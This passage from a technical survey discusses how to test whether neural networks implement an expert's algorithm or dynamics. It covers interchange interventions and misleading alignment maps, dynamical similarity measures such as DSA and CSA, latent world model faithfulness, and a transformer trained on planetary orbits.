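Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, if the activations have unlimited precision. The third may fail in theory for some language models, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

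The carry example shows roughly why the theorem is true. Since every sum produces its own pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated map can assign the label "carry 1" to the pattern for 27 + 64. Changing the label to "carry 0" creates a combination that matches no ordinary sum. The map can translate that combination back into any unused activations that make the network output 81, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. All the swaps succeed because the map itself applies the carry, whatever method the network uses to add.

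The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to train one. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the network should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second of the two names. With a flexible map, 100% of swaps matched this algorithm in untrained language models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they cannot do the task.

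Flexible maps also removed evidence about where a variable is. On the task with four objects, rotations worked well in the first layer and failed in the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found. A flexible map scored almost perfectly in every layer, so a researcher could not use its scores to tell where the network compares the objects.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the experiment with names, a linear map scored nearly perfectly only after the network had finished training, and its score during training roughly followed the network's own ability, as one would hope if the method detects a learned algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues (2025) say that they cannot justify this intuition formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. Other studies have found concepts that networks do not store linearly. The dilemma in the paper's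 title is that linear maps would miss these concepts, while more complicated maps can more easily succeed by accident.

Another reply is that the map has overfitted. The theorem assumes complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, and it does not guarantee that the map will work on inputs the researcher did not use to build it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that has captured something general about the network should also work for new names. Ordinary held-out examples did not expose the problem, because the flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names.

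Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. A researcher with good reason to think that a concept is stored linearly can restrict the map to a linear one. Otherwise she has to weigh the map's complexity against its accuracy, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* shows that a linear map can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose one direction in a network's activations separates the inputs by some feature, and a different direction affects the output. If an alignment map combines the two, swapping the combination makes the feature appear to control the output, even though the network never uses the feature to produce it.

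The main example is a false rule of English under which a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one, as in "the man next to the counter is" and "the woman next to the counter are". A hypothetical network uses correct grammar but has an extra neuron, g, whose value is −1 for male subjects and +1 for female ones. No other part of the network uses g. Another value, v, determines the verb, which is plural if v is positive and singular if it is negative. For every singular subject, v is −0.5. An alignment map can use the sum and difference of g and v, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees, apart from scale and sign.

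| | g | v | g + v | g − v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man (base) | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | singular |
| Woman (source) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | singular |
| Man, with g + v from the woman | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | plural |

Both subjects normally get a singular verb, but the swap produces a plural one. Although v was the same in both sentences and g has no effect on anything, gender therefore appears to control the verb.

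Sutter and colleagues (2026) prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever three conditions hold:

- Steering: moving the activations far enough along one direction reliably produces one output, and moving them far enough the other way produces the other. Call the distance needed s.
- Separation: along a second direction, every input with the feature lies above some value d, and every input without it lies below −d.
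- Enough room: the two directions are not the same, and the inputs within each group lie close enough together.

The third condition follows from what the map has to do. It must turn the difference between the two groups, which is at least 2d, into a push along the steering direction. If the activations normally reach as far as m in that direction, the push may have to be as large as m + s to change the output. The map therefore multiplies differences by (m + s)/2d. It multiplies differences within a group by the same amount, and these must not change the output. The condition is

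(m + s)/2d × (largest difference within a group) < (smallest distance from any input to the steering threshold)

For example, if d = 1, m = 3 and s = 1, the multiplier is 2. Inputs in the same group that differ by at most 0.1 are then pushed by at most 0.2, so every input must be more than 0.2 away from the threshold.

These conditions don't require the network to connect the two directions, which can be at right angles or concern unrelated concepts. Sutter and colleagues also prove a version for rotations, with stricter conditions, so the same problem can affect distributed alignment search in its usual form.

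They then looked for such cases in real language models. Their map rotates all the activations and applies a general linear map to two of the resulting values, so it is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia 1B, an open language model that handles both gender and number correctly, they found a combination that made the subject's gender control the verb's number. This shows that a successful swap alone does not establish that a network follows a rule. The result is harmless in this case, because nobody would propose that gender controls number and the network's normal output contradicts it.

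The carry is a more serious case because it is a plausible hypothesis. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. When the researchers removed the two-dimensional part of the activations that this map had found, Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional parts left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points between trials.

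The part the map found may thus have some effect, but far less than a record of the carry should. If all pairs of ones digits are equally common, 45% of sums need a carry, so a network that lost its only record of the carry and always used 0 would get those sums wrong. The removal test isn't conclusive, because other parts of a language model can sometimes compensate for a missing one. It also doesn't rule out a carry that the network stores non-linearly somewhere else.

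The researchers also moved the activations of test sums to many points on the plane that the map had found and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry formed separate clusters, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay in a direction perpendicular to the line between the clusters. When the researchers repeated this for a genuine rule, that verbs agree with their subjects in number, the singular and plural sentences each already lay in the region for their own verb form.

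They could also link the same carry direction to changes in the answer other than 10. This is probably the clearest sign of a problem, because no method of addition would add 10 for a carry in one analysis and a different amount in another. The amount must therefore come from the map.

### The dispute over unused directions

A similar dispute had begun two years earlier. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues (2024) described swaps that combine two directions in the activations. One has no effect on the output, and the other is "dormant", meaning that it affects the output but doesn't vary between ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues called the results interpretability illusions because the swap depends on a part of the activations that the rest of the network doesn't use.

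Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation can be right even if it involves a part of the network that later layers don't use. A network may store a real variable along a direction that later layers use only in part. Suppose it represents inflammation as equal changes in two neurons, and the next layer uses only the first. Swapping both neurons would still be a valid swap of the network's inflammation variable, even though the second neuron is unused.

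In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues raise a different objection, that the network does not connect the direction that separates inputs to the steering direction. The first may have a real use in some other task, and the second may be active in ordinary sentences. Sutter and colleagues do not object to ignored directions as such, and their examples don't need them. On this view, the illusions that Makelov and colleagues described are a special case.

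This answers Wu's point but leaves the important term, "operate independently", undefined. Sutter and colleagues say it is difficult to define when two directions in a network do this, and offer two conditions, either of which should usually be sufficient: the two concepts are unrelated in the training data, or movement along one direction does not change how the other affects the output. Gender and verb number meet the first condition, but the carry does not, because a carry should raise the tens digit. The argument about Llama therefore depends on the geometry and the removal test, and is less certain than the argument about gender.

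### Several algorithms can pass the same tests

Even without a misleading map, a successful test may not identify one algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) summarises a result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that several algorithms can fit the same circuit (a part of the network that is sufficient to produce some behaviour), and several circuits can fit the same algorithm. The algorithm is therefore not identifiable, in the sense used earlier for causal models.

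Some of this is harmless. The trivial model, which computes the answer in one step, passes whenever a correct detailed algorithm does, just as a graph without inflammation can agree with the physician's graph. Other cases are real conflicts. The logic problems that Pîslar and colleagues used include expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". A network could evaluate the expression in brackets and then reverse the result, or first rewrite the whole expression as "X or not Y". The two methods always give the same output but compute different intermediate values.

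Interchange interventions are meant to distinguish such algorithms by testing their intermediate values, but how well they do this depends on the accuracy required. When Pîslar and colleagues required 80% accuracy, every variable they tested in layer 10 could cover all 64 inputs, including variables from both algorithms. Differences appeared only at stricter thresholds. A score of 80% for the expert's algorithm is therefore weak evidence if nobody has tested a rival algorithm.

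This problem is separate from the one in *Parasite Features*. Even if a search found exactly one algorithm and one map that fit, the map could still join two unrelated directions. But spurious combinations make the ambiguity worse, because they let more algorithms fit.

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying the algorithm. They create variants of each network by changing parts that do not matter for the task. Then they check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If there is no consistent difference, they treat the two networks as sharing an algorithm.

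They tested this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. On the similarity measure, which runs from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. An expert who can program her own algorithm into a network could compare a trained network with it in the same way. The evidence would be indirect, because similar activations do not show how the trained network uses them.

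### Better tests and narrower claims

An interchange intervention tests whether changing some activations is sufficient to change the output in the expected way, while a removal test checks whether the network needs those activations for its normal work. For the carry in Llama, the two tests gave opposite results, so a researcher who ran only the interchange intervention would have reached the wrong conclusion. Researchers can also train a network to pass interchange interventions, but the same questions apply to the trained network.

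A researcher should also run the search on cases where it ought to fail. Geiger and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to random networks and found that it did no better than chance when the networks were small. Accuracy rose when the hidden layers were far larger than the input, because the search had more random structure to choose from. The physician could likewise search for a map under which a patient's record number controls lung damage. If the search finds one, then its success with inflammation is only weak evidence that the network matches the physician's model.

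Held-out inputs are most useful if they differ from the training inputs in a way that matters, as the experiment with new names showed. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has a private test set for that task with names and objects absent from the public data. Geiger and colleagues reported their original scores on the same pairs of inputs they used to learn the rotation, so those scores alone cannot rule out overfitting. For addition, a researcher could learn the map on some pairs of ones digits and test it on others.

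A reported accuracy is also only an estimate from a sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives ways to calculate how far it could be from the true value. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 swaps and δ = 0.05, that is 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

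The formula does not apply if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, so Asiaee also gives limits that hold whenever the researcher stops. The simplest version allows an error of 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps. In experiments, a version that adapts to the variation in the results needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps to certify a claim. Researchers can also concentrate on the kinds of swap that seem to fail, as long as they weight the results to correct for this.

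Any such guarantee applies to a stated set of inputs and interventions. If an abstraction has many variables, swapping each with a probability of 10% is a much milder test than swapping each with a probability of 50%, and the two tests can give different accuracies for the same network. Certainty about the score also doesn't settle how to interpret it, since a map that joined two unrelated directions and passed every swap would be guaranteed a high score too.

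The evidence therefore has to match the claim. A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a quantity from the network's activations. It supports only the claim in the first row of the table below, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

| Claim about the carry | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations contain it | A probe predicts it for new sums |
| Changing some part of the activations changes the answer as a carry would | Swaps succeed for new sums |
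| The network uses that part to add | Removing it harms sums with a carry much more than removing a random part does |
| The network adds by the school method | The other variables and links also pass, and rival algorithms fail the same tests |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence supports the first two claims but counts against the third for the part of the activations that the researchers found. A teacher would have no good evidence that Llama adds as her pupils do, even though it gives the right answer about 99% of the time and the swaps have the effects her method predicts.

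## Agreement about change over time

Unlike an addition problem, a disease continues from one day to the next. Suppose the hospital's network predicts a patient's state tomorrow from the state today, and the physician's equations do the same with her own variables. A small daily difference between the two might fade within a week or grow until their forecasts are completely different. The physician therefore has to compare the rules each model uses for change, as well as single predictions.

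### Evolving and translating in either order

Let F be the network's rule for one day's change, G the expert's rule, and h the alignment map, which translates a network state x into the expert's variables. The models agree about change if, for every state,

h(F(x)) = G(h(x))

The condition h(F(x)) = G(h(x)) compares two ways to reach the next day's state in the expert's model. The left side advances the network by one day with F, then translates the result with h. The right side translates the network's current state first, then advances the expert's model by one day with G. Causal abstraction has the same form, with an intervention in place of the one-day change. If the two sides are equal for every state, they stay equal over any number of days, because each day's result is the next day's starting point. If doctors can choose a treatment a, the condition becomes h(F(x, a)) = G(h(x), a),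 and it must hold for every treatment the expert's model covers.

When h is invertible, the relation is a conjugacy, like the one between the decaying drug level and its logarithm in the earlier example.

Expert models usually have far fewer variables than networks, so h discards part of the network's state and has no inverse. Mathematicians usually call this weaker relation a semi-conjugacy. It is still demanding, because two states that the expert cannot tell apart today must also look the same to her tomorrow. Suppose the network's rules amount to

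inflammation tomorrow = 0.8 × inflammation + 2

damage tomorrow = 0.7 × damage + 0.3 × inflammation

An expert model can leave out damage, since inflammation doesn't depend on it, but it must include inflammation to predict damage. If two patients both have damage of 2 today but inflammation of 4 and 10, their damage tomorrow will be 2.6 and 4.4. A rule that uses only today's damage would predict the same value for both patients.

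An invertible h can also be too flexible. Suppose one drug level halves each day and another falls by 20% each day. The map h(x) = x^0.322 turns the first into the second, because 0.5^0.322 = 0.8. The two systems are therefore conjugate, but a pharmacologist would say they disagree, because one drug has a half-life of one day and the other of about three. Requiring h and its inverse to be smooth rules out this map, which is infinitely steep at zero. Choosing h before the comparison, as when comparing formulas, is a better protection.

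Real models never meet the condition exactly, so Wang, Li and Han (2023), in *Similarity Between Two Dynamical Systems*, treat conjugacy as a matter of degree. They translate one system's path with h and look for the h that minimizes the average squared distance from the other system's path. The test needs paths from many starting states, because a map can match a single pair of paths point by point, whatever the systems' rules, as long as neither path returns to an earlier state.

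### Four partial tests

Nobody can check every state of a large network, so researchers test consequences of the condition instead.

| Test | What it compares | A wrong model that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| One-step error | The next state | One whose small errors add up |
| Long-run trajectories | Whole paths from matched starts | One that is right only near the paths tested |
| Fixed points and attractors | Where the system settles | One that settles at the right level at the wrong speed |
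| Conserved quantities | Totals that should never change | One that keeps the total but moves at the wrong speed |

Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, cause trouble for the first two tests. A standard example is the logistic map, a simple model of a population x, measured as a share of its maximum:

x next year = k × x × (1 − x)

With k = 4 the map is chaotic. Two runs of the correct equation, one starting at 0.3 and the other at 0.3001, differ by only 0.03 after eight years, but after twelve the first is at 0.55 and the second at 0.15. Since every measured starting value contains some error, even a perfect model would fail a test of long trajectories. Weather forecasts eventually fail for the same reason, however good their physics is.

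A model in the same family can have a small one-step error and still get the long-term behavior wrong. The predictions for next year from the maps with k = 3.82 and k = 3.83 never differ by more than 0.0025. But with k = 3.83 almost every population ends up repeating the values 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, while with k = 3.82 no three-year cycle exists and the population varies irregularly.

For chaotic systems, researchers can compare properties that persist despite small errors, such as how often the system visits each region and the Lyapunov exponent (the average rate at which nearby runs separate). *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) includes measures of both in a set of tests for models of brain activity. Neither property determines the order in which the system visits its states, so researchers should also compare many runs that are too short for the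 errors to grow much.

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, such as the level at which a patient's inflammation settles. An attractor is a state or set of states that the system approaches from nearby. It can be a fixed point, a cycle or something more complicated. If the commuting condition holds, h maps every fixed point of the network to a fixed point of the expert model. The physician's equation for inflammation has only one fixed point for each dose, so a network with a second, chronic level of inflammation at the same dose would contradict the equation.

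Versteeg and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce recorded brain activity almost perfectly and still contain features that the real system lacks, including extra fixed points. Models with such extra features often reproduce the activity better than models without them, so choosing the best-fitting model can favour the wrong dynamics. Comparing the model's fixed points with those in the expert's model would reveal extra ones, but not an error in speed like the one in the earlier lung damage example.

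Conserved quantities can be tested without matched paths. In a closed epidemic, the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people always add up to the population. A frictionless spring has constant energy, equal in suitable units to position² + velocity². Suppose a model updates the spring 50 times a second by adding 0.02 × velocity to the position and subtracting 0.02 × position from the velocity. Each step raises the energy by only 0.04%, but after 5,000 steps the spring has more than seven times its original energy. A model that conserves energy can still be wrong, just as a network can predict a planet's path and contain the wrong law of gravitation.

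### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

These tests assume that the researcher knows which states to match. A neuroscientist comparing an artificial network with a brain may have no alignment map at all. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) for such cases. It has four steps:

1. Record measurements from each system at regular intervals.
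2. Join each measurement to several earlier ones, which supply information that a single moment lacks, such as speed.
3. Compress these longer lists of numbers, and fit a matrix A that predicts each compressed list from the one before.
4. Find the rotation or reflection C that brings the two systems' matrices closest together.

The distance between the systems is

min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C appears twice because it has to turn both the system's position and the direction in which it moves.

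A matrix can describe only linear change, but a nonlinear system can become linear when described with more quantities. Suppose the rules are u → 0.5u and v → 0.8v + u². If we add w = u², then w → 0.25w and v → 0.8v + w, so all three rules are linear. The Koopman operator extends this idea to every quantity that can be calculated from the state. That usually means infinitely many quantities, so the fitted matrix is only an approximation.

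Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next. The networks had all learned to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. Earlier research had found that such networks all store the eight possible memories as stable fixed points arranged like the corners of a cube. Comparing the shapes of their activity separated the networks by architecture, but the DSA distances between them were close to zero, as expected for networks with the same dynamics.

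DSA also distinguished systems that looked alike. The researchers adjusted the inputs to three kinds of system until their average paths were the same. One kind had two stable resting states, another had a line of them, and the third had only one. A simple classifier using DSA distances told them apart almost perfectly. In another test, bending a ring-shaped attractor barely changed the distance, but cutting the ring open raised it sharply.

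### Why rotations are the wrong translation

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, object that conjugate systems need not be related by a rotation, and that systems related by a rotation need not be conjugate. A small example shows the first problem. Let two quantities, measured as differences from their usual levels, change according to the matrix

A = [[0.9, 0.2], [−0.2, 0.9]]

The first quantity tomorrow is 0.9 times itself plus 0.2 times the second, and the second is 0.9 times itself minus 0.2 times the first. Now multiply the second quantity by 10, as when switching from centimetres to millimetres. The matrix becomes

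B = [[0.9, 0.02], [−2, 0.9]]

Both matrices have the eigenvalues 0.9 ± 0.2i, so both systems spiral towards zero at the same rate. But the norm of A is 1.30 and that of B is 2.37. Rotations and reflections don't change a matrix's norm, so they can't bring the distance below 1.07, the difference between the two norms. The minimum is 1.81, because rotating A has no effect on it and reflecting it makes the match worse. If C could be any invertible matrix, multiplying the second coordinate by 10 would reduce the distance to zero. Ostrow and colleagues mention allowing any invertible C as an option for researchers who care only about conjugacy, but the resulting measure lacks some properties of a proper distance.

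This example compares the matrices directly. In Ostrow and colleagues' full procedure, the compression step also gives the data equal variance in every direction. This would remove differences caused by a simple change of units when both datasets cover the same paths, but generally not those caused by a nonlinear change of coordinates.

The opposite error, a distance of zero between systems that differ, is more serious for an expert. Reflecting A gives [[0.9, −0.2], [0.2, 0.9]], so the DSA distance between the two systems is zero, yet both cross-effects have changed sign. Suppose the first quantity is the number of predators and the second the number of prey. With A, plentiful prey increase the number of predators, and plentiful predators reduce the number of prey. With the reflected matrix, plentiful prey reduce the number of predators, and plentiful predators increase the number of prey.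 The systems are conjugate because swapping the names would make them match, but an ecologist who knows which animal is which cannot accept the swap.

Two systems can have matching Koopman operators even when no one-to-one relabelling of states turns one system into the other. Godara and colleagues consider endless sequences of symbols that shift one place at each step. The Koopman operator for two-symbol sequences matches the one for three-symbol sequences under an infinite-dimensional rotation. But 8 of the two-symbol sequences return to their starting point after three steps, compared with 27 of the three-symbol ones. A one-to-one relabelling would preserve that number, so the systems are not conjugate.

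Their alternative, Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA), begins with a family of possible maps h. For each map, it calculates a matrix P that shows how the measurements change when h translates the states. If F and G now stand for the two fitted matrices, the score is the smallest value of

‖PF − GP‖ / ‖P‖

over all the maps in the family. This is the commuting condition again, written for measurements instead of states.

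Godara and colleagues tested DSA and CSA on logistic maps with ten values of k. They distorted the coordinates of one copy of each system and checked whether the pattern of distances between the systems stayed the same. As the distortion grew, the correlation between the DSA distances before and after it fell below 0.5. The correlation for CSA stayed close to 1, and CSA also recovered the size of the distortion. In a test with time-delayed measurements, the scaled DSA distance between conjugate systems reached 0.5 to 0.8, while the CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08. However, their version of the delay procedure doesn't equalise the variances, so this test may exaggerate DSA's weakness.

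CSA also had a large advantage because the family of maps it searched always contained the right one. The version for time-delayed measurements even used the systems' true equations to calculate P. With real data, a family that is too small could miss a conjugacy, and one that is too large could include maps like x^0.322, which make different half-lives look the same. A physician who already has an alignment map h can skip this search and calculate the difference between h(F(x)) and G(h(x)) directly.

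Most other successors of DSA address different problems. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) speeds up DSA and chooses the size of the matrices automatically, but it keeps the search over rotations, so the objection still applies. *KoopSTD* (2025) separates fast changes from slow ones. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of outside inputs, which matters when one of the inputs is a treatment.

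### World models that succeed with poor predictions

A latent world model compresses observations into latent variables and predicts how they will change after each action. An agent can use these predictions to plan. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studies three such models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simulated tasks with known physics. In Pendulum the agent swings up a pendulum, in CartPole it moves a cart to swing up and balance a pole, and in Reacher it moves a two-jointed arm to a target.

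They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, the commuting condition, is that predicting the next latent state gives the same result as observing the next moment and encoding it. The second is that different physical states never share a latent state. Without the second condition, a network that encoded everything as zero would pass, since it could always predict the next zero. Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, avoided a similar problem when they trained one network to imitate the internal dynamics of many others. They mapped the imitating network's states to each original network's states, because a map in the other direction could have sent every state to zero.

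Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure the first condition with latent rollout consistency. The model predicts its latent variables many steps ahead, given only the starting state and the actions. The score measures how closely these predictions match the latent variables the model infers from the real observations, with 100% being a perfect match. They test the second condition by training probes to recover the physical state.

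To check these measures, they damaged a planner that used the true simulator. When they added noise to the dynamics, probes still recovered the state perfectly, but consistency and reward fell. A probe therefore cannot detect wrong dynamics. When they added noise to the encoder and left the dynamics exact, consistency collapsed, though reward could stay high. A low consistency score may therefore come from a small error in the starting state that grew over time, as in the logistic map.

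Task success was weak evidence of faithful dynamics. In one version of CartPole, TD-MPC2 received a single image and the true velocities. It earned a reward of 865, almost as much as the 878 it earned when given the full physical state, but its consistency after 30 steps was 5%. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, consistency and reward were not correlated across tasks.

TD-MPC2 also learns which situations and actions lead to reward, and this can make up for bad predictions. When the researchers removed the parts that learn this and planned with the latent dynamics alone, versions with high consistency performed as well as before, but the versions that learned Pendulum and CartPole from images did much worse.

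When LeWM received the physical state directly, it solved CartPole with a consistency of 99.9% after 30 steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's conclusion that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully is therefore too strong for models that are given the state. The failures mainly concern models that have to infer it from images or other complicated observations.

Velocity is a large part of the difficulty. A single image shows where the pole is but not which way it is moving, so the network has to compare images a fraction of a second apart. This magnifies small errors in position. If the images are 0.02 seconds apart and each position is off by up to 1 millimetre, the estimated velocity can be off by 10 centimetres per second. Across the three tasks, probes recovered velocities less accurately than positions, and the difference was greatest for models trained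 on images.

Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities at the start of each CartPole prediction raised its consistency after ten steps from 30% to 81%. LeWM also improved, but DreamerV3 did not. Even LeWM's better predictions increased reward only slightly, because swinging up the pole takes much longer than the 30 steps over which they were accurate.

The other difficulty is the complicated relation between the state and the observation. The researchers replaced the images with a scrambled version of the full physical state. LeWM solved CartPole after one layer of scrambling but failed after two. The scrambling transformations lose no information, so missing information cannot explain that failure.

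### Learning the change instead of the next state

Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, tried to correct these problems. Their model learns how fast each latent variable changes, rather than its next value:

next latent state = current latent state + time step × learned rate of change

During training, the network predicts up to 40 steps ahead and compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the observation at that step. Small errors therefore add up over the predicted steps, and the network can learn to reduce them. It never receives a reward. To plan, it searches for actions that lead to the latent state of a target image.

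The table compares the better of two versions of world2vec with the earlier models, and all of them use images. Consistency is the average over the three tasks after one second, and the highest possible reward is 1,000.

| Model | Consistency | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 16% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
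| world2vec | 98% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

The researchers chose world2vec's settings using a measure of prediction closely related to consistency, which gives it an advantage in the consistency column. The rewards are a more independent check, and they show that its predictions are good enough for planning in two of the three tasks.

Training on longer predictions made the greatest difference. On CartPole, a version trained to predict one step ahead had a consistency of 0% after one second, compared with 95% for a version trained on 40 steps. Learning the rate of change helped less in some settings. When the model had as many latent variables as the system has state variables, a version that predicted the next state directly reached 95.1%, compared with 95.7% for the version that learned the rate.

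CartPole also shows why faithfulness needs its second condition. The other version of world2vec had a consistency of 89% on this task, but probes explained only 39% of the variation in the physical state. It predicted its own latent variables well, but they seem to have lost much of the important information about the cart and pole. This may partly explain its low reward.

Schmidt and colleagues also made the learned rates readable by building them from a short list of powers and products of the latent variables. They tested this on 71 chaotic systems with scrambled observations. A linear translation of the latent variables typically explained about 70% of the variation in the true state without random disturbances, and about 97% with strong disturbances, which move the system in more directions. They show the recovered equations for one system, chosen partly because repeated training runs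 gave similar coefficients. Translating the latent variables into physical ones also required the true states, which an expert studying a real system may not have.

### When the mechanism itself changes

All these comparisons assume one rule for the whole period, but a patient may start a drug or a virus may become resistant to it. Suppose a patient's inflammation follows the first rule below before treatment and the second during treatment:

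tomorrow = 0.8 × today + 2

tomorrow = 0.5 × today + 2

Inflammation settles around 10 before treatment and around 4 during it. Suppose it varies around each level with a variance of 1, and both periods have the same number of days. A single straight line that predicts each day's inflammation from the previous day's, fitted to all the days, then has a slope of 0.965. This implies that inflammation closes only 3.5% of the gap to its resting level each day, but the true figures are 20% before treatment and 50% during it. The line mostly reflects the difference in level between the two periods, so a network could match it closely and still get both daily rates wrong.

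The physician might reply that the mechanism never changed. If T is 0 before treatment and 1 during it, one equation covers every day:

tomorrow = today + 2 − 0.2 × today − 0.3 × T × today

A change of treatment therefore needs no separate rule if both models include treatment as an input. A real change of mechanism would alter the equation. For example, drug resistance would reduce the 0.3, and a second infection might raise the 2.

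In that case the researcher can test the commuting condition within each period s:

h(F_s(x)) = G_s(h(x))

The researcher should use the same map h for every period. If she fitted a new map for each one, a map like x^0.322 could make two periods look identical even though the rate of recovery had changed. *A General Metric for the Similarity of Both Stochastic and Deterministic System Dynamics* applies one measure both to two different systems and to one system at two different times. Comparing a system with itself over time can help to find when an ecosystem changed or a machine part began to fail. If the researcher has to estimate the date of a change, she should test the resulting rules on data she did not use to choose the date.

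Finding a change at the right time does not show which part of the mechanism changed. Suppose a patient's daily recovery on the drug falls from 50% to 40%. The drug may have become weaker, with its coefficient falling from 0.3 to 0.2, or natural recovery may have slowed from 0.2 to 0.1. Both explanations fit the data from every day on the drug. A few days without it would distinguish them, because daily recovery from inflammation would then be 20% in the first case and 10% in the second.

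Comparing each period separately is easiest when the inputs stay constant within it. Versteeg and colleagues describe an artificial network that remembers a direction and later reports it. While the network remembers, its fixed points form a ring, with each direction at a different point on the ring. When the response phase begins, the ring rotates so that the stored direction affects the output. Anyone looking for one set of fixed points across the whole task would miss this rotation.

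Inputs that nobody recorded are harder to deal with. Let x(t) be the state on day t, and let F be any rule at all. The rule fits the data perfectly if the model may add an unrecorded input each day equal to

x(t + 1) − F(x(t))

Versteeg and colleagues call a milder form of this problem dynamical misattribution, in which a model attributes a system's own behaviour to outside influences that did not occur. A network could fit a patient's recovery by inferring daily doses that were never given, without learning how inflammation subsides. Hospital records can show that a dose was never given, but they may not show whether a second infection occurred.

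The timing of a change can also be part of the mechanism. If doctors start the drug whenever inflammation rises above 8, comparing the network with the physician's model separately before and after the drug starts leaves out that rule. The network needs such a rule to predict the full course of an illness, so the physician should also check when it predicts treatment will begin.

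## Planetary orbits: different laws behind the same predictions

Since the seventeenth century, astronomers have had two good accounts of how planets move, and for most purposes they make the same predictions. Johannes Kepler described the path. A planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. An astronomer who uses this account fits an ellipse to the positions so far and continues along it. Isaac Newton described the cause. The sun pulls on the planet with a force

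F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the sun's, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force changes the planet's velocity, the velocity changes its position, and the ellipse is the result.

Newton's account needs very little history. If x is the planet's position relative to the sun, in units where Gm₂ = 1, and Δt is a short time step, then

next x ≈ 2 × (current x) − (previous x) − Δt² × (current x)/r³

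The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. In a circular orbit of radius 1 with Δt = 0.2, a planet that was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0) would move to (1.020, 0.199) if there were no force. The full formula gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

The accounts give different predictions when something disturbs the planet. Suppose a collision at (1, 0) halves the planet's speed, so that it falls to within 0.14 of the sun. With small enough steps, Newton's formula gives the new path from the first two positions after the collision. At that point, an ellipse fitted to the last hundred positions would still mostly describe the old circle. A network trained only on undisturbed orbits could therefore predict those orbits equally well using either account or neither.

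### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence lists the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the planets do not pull on one another. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so the network predicts the next position as a language model predicts the next word. The training data contained 20 billion tokens.

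The transformer's predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. Planets move only a little between observations, so a better test is to compare the transformer with a baseline that predicts no movement. One step ahead, the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's.

To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues tested how it learns something new. Any learner that generalises from a few examples must prefer some patterns to others, and these preferences are its inductive bias. In Newton's account, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine everything that happens next. A network that has learned this account should generalise in terms of that state. The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe, although it fine-tunes the whole network instead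 of reading its activations.

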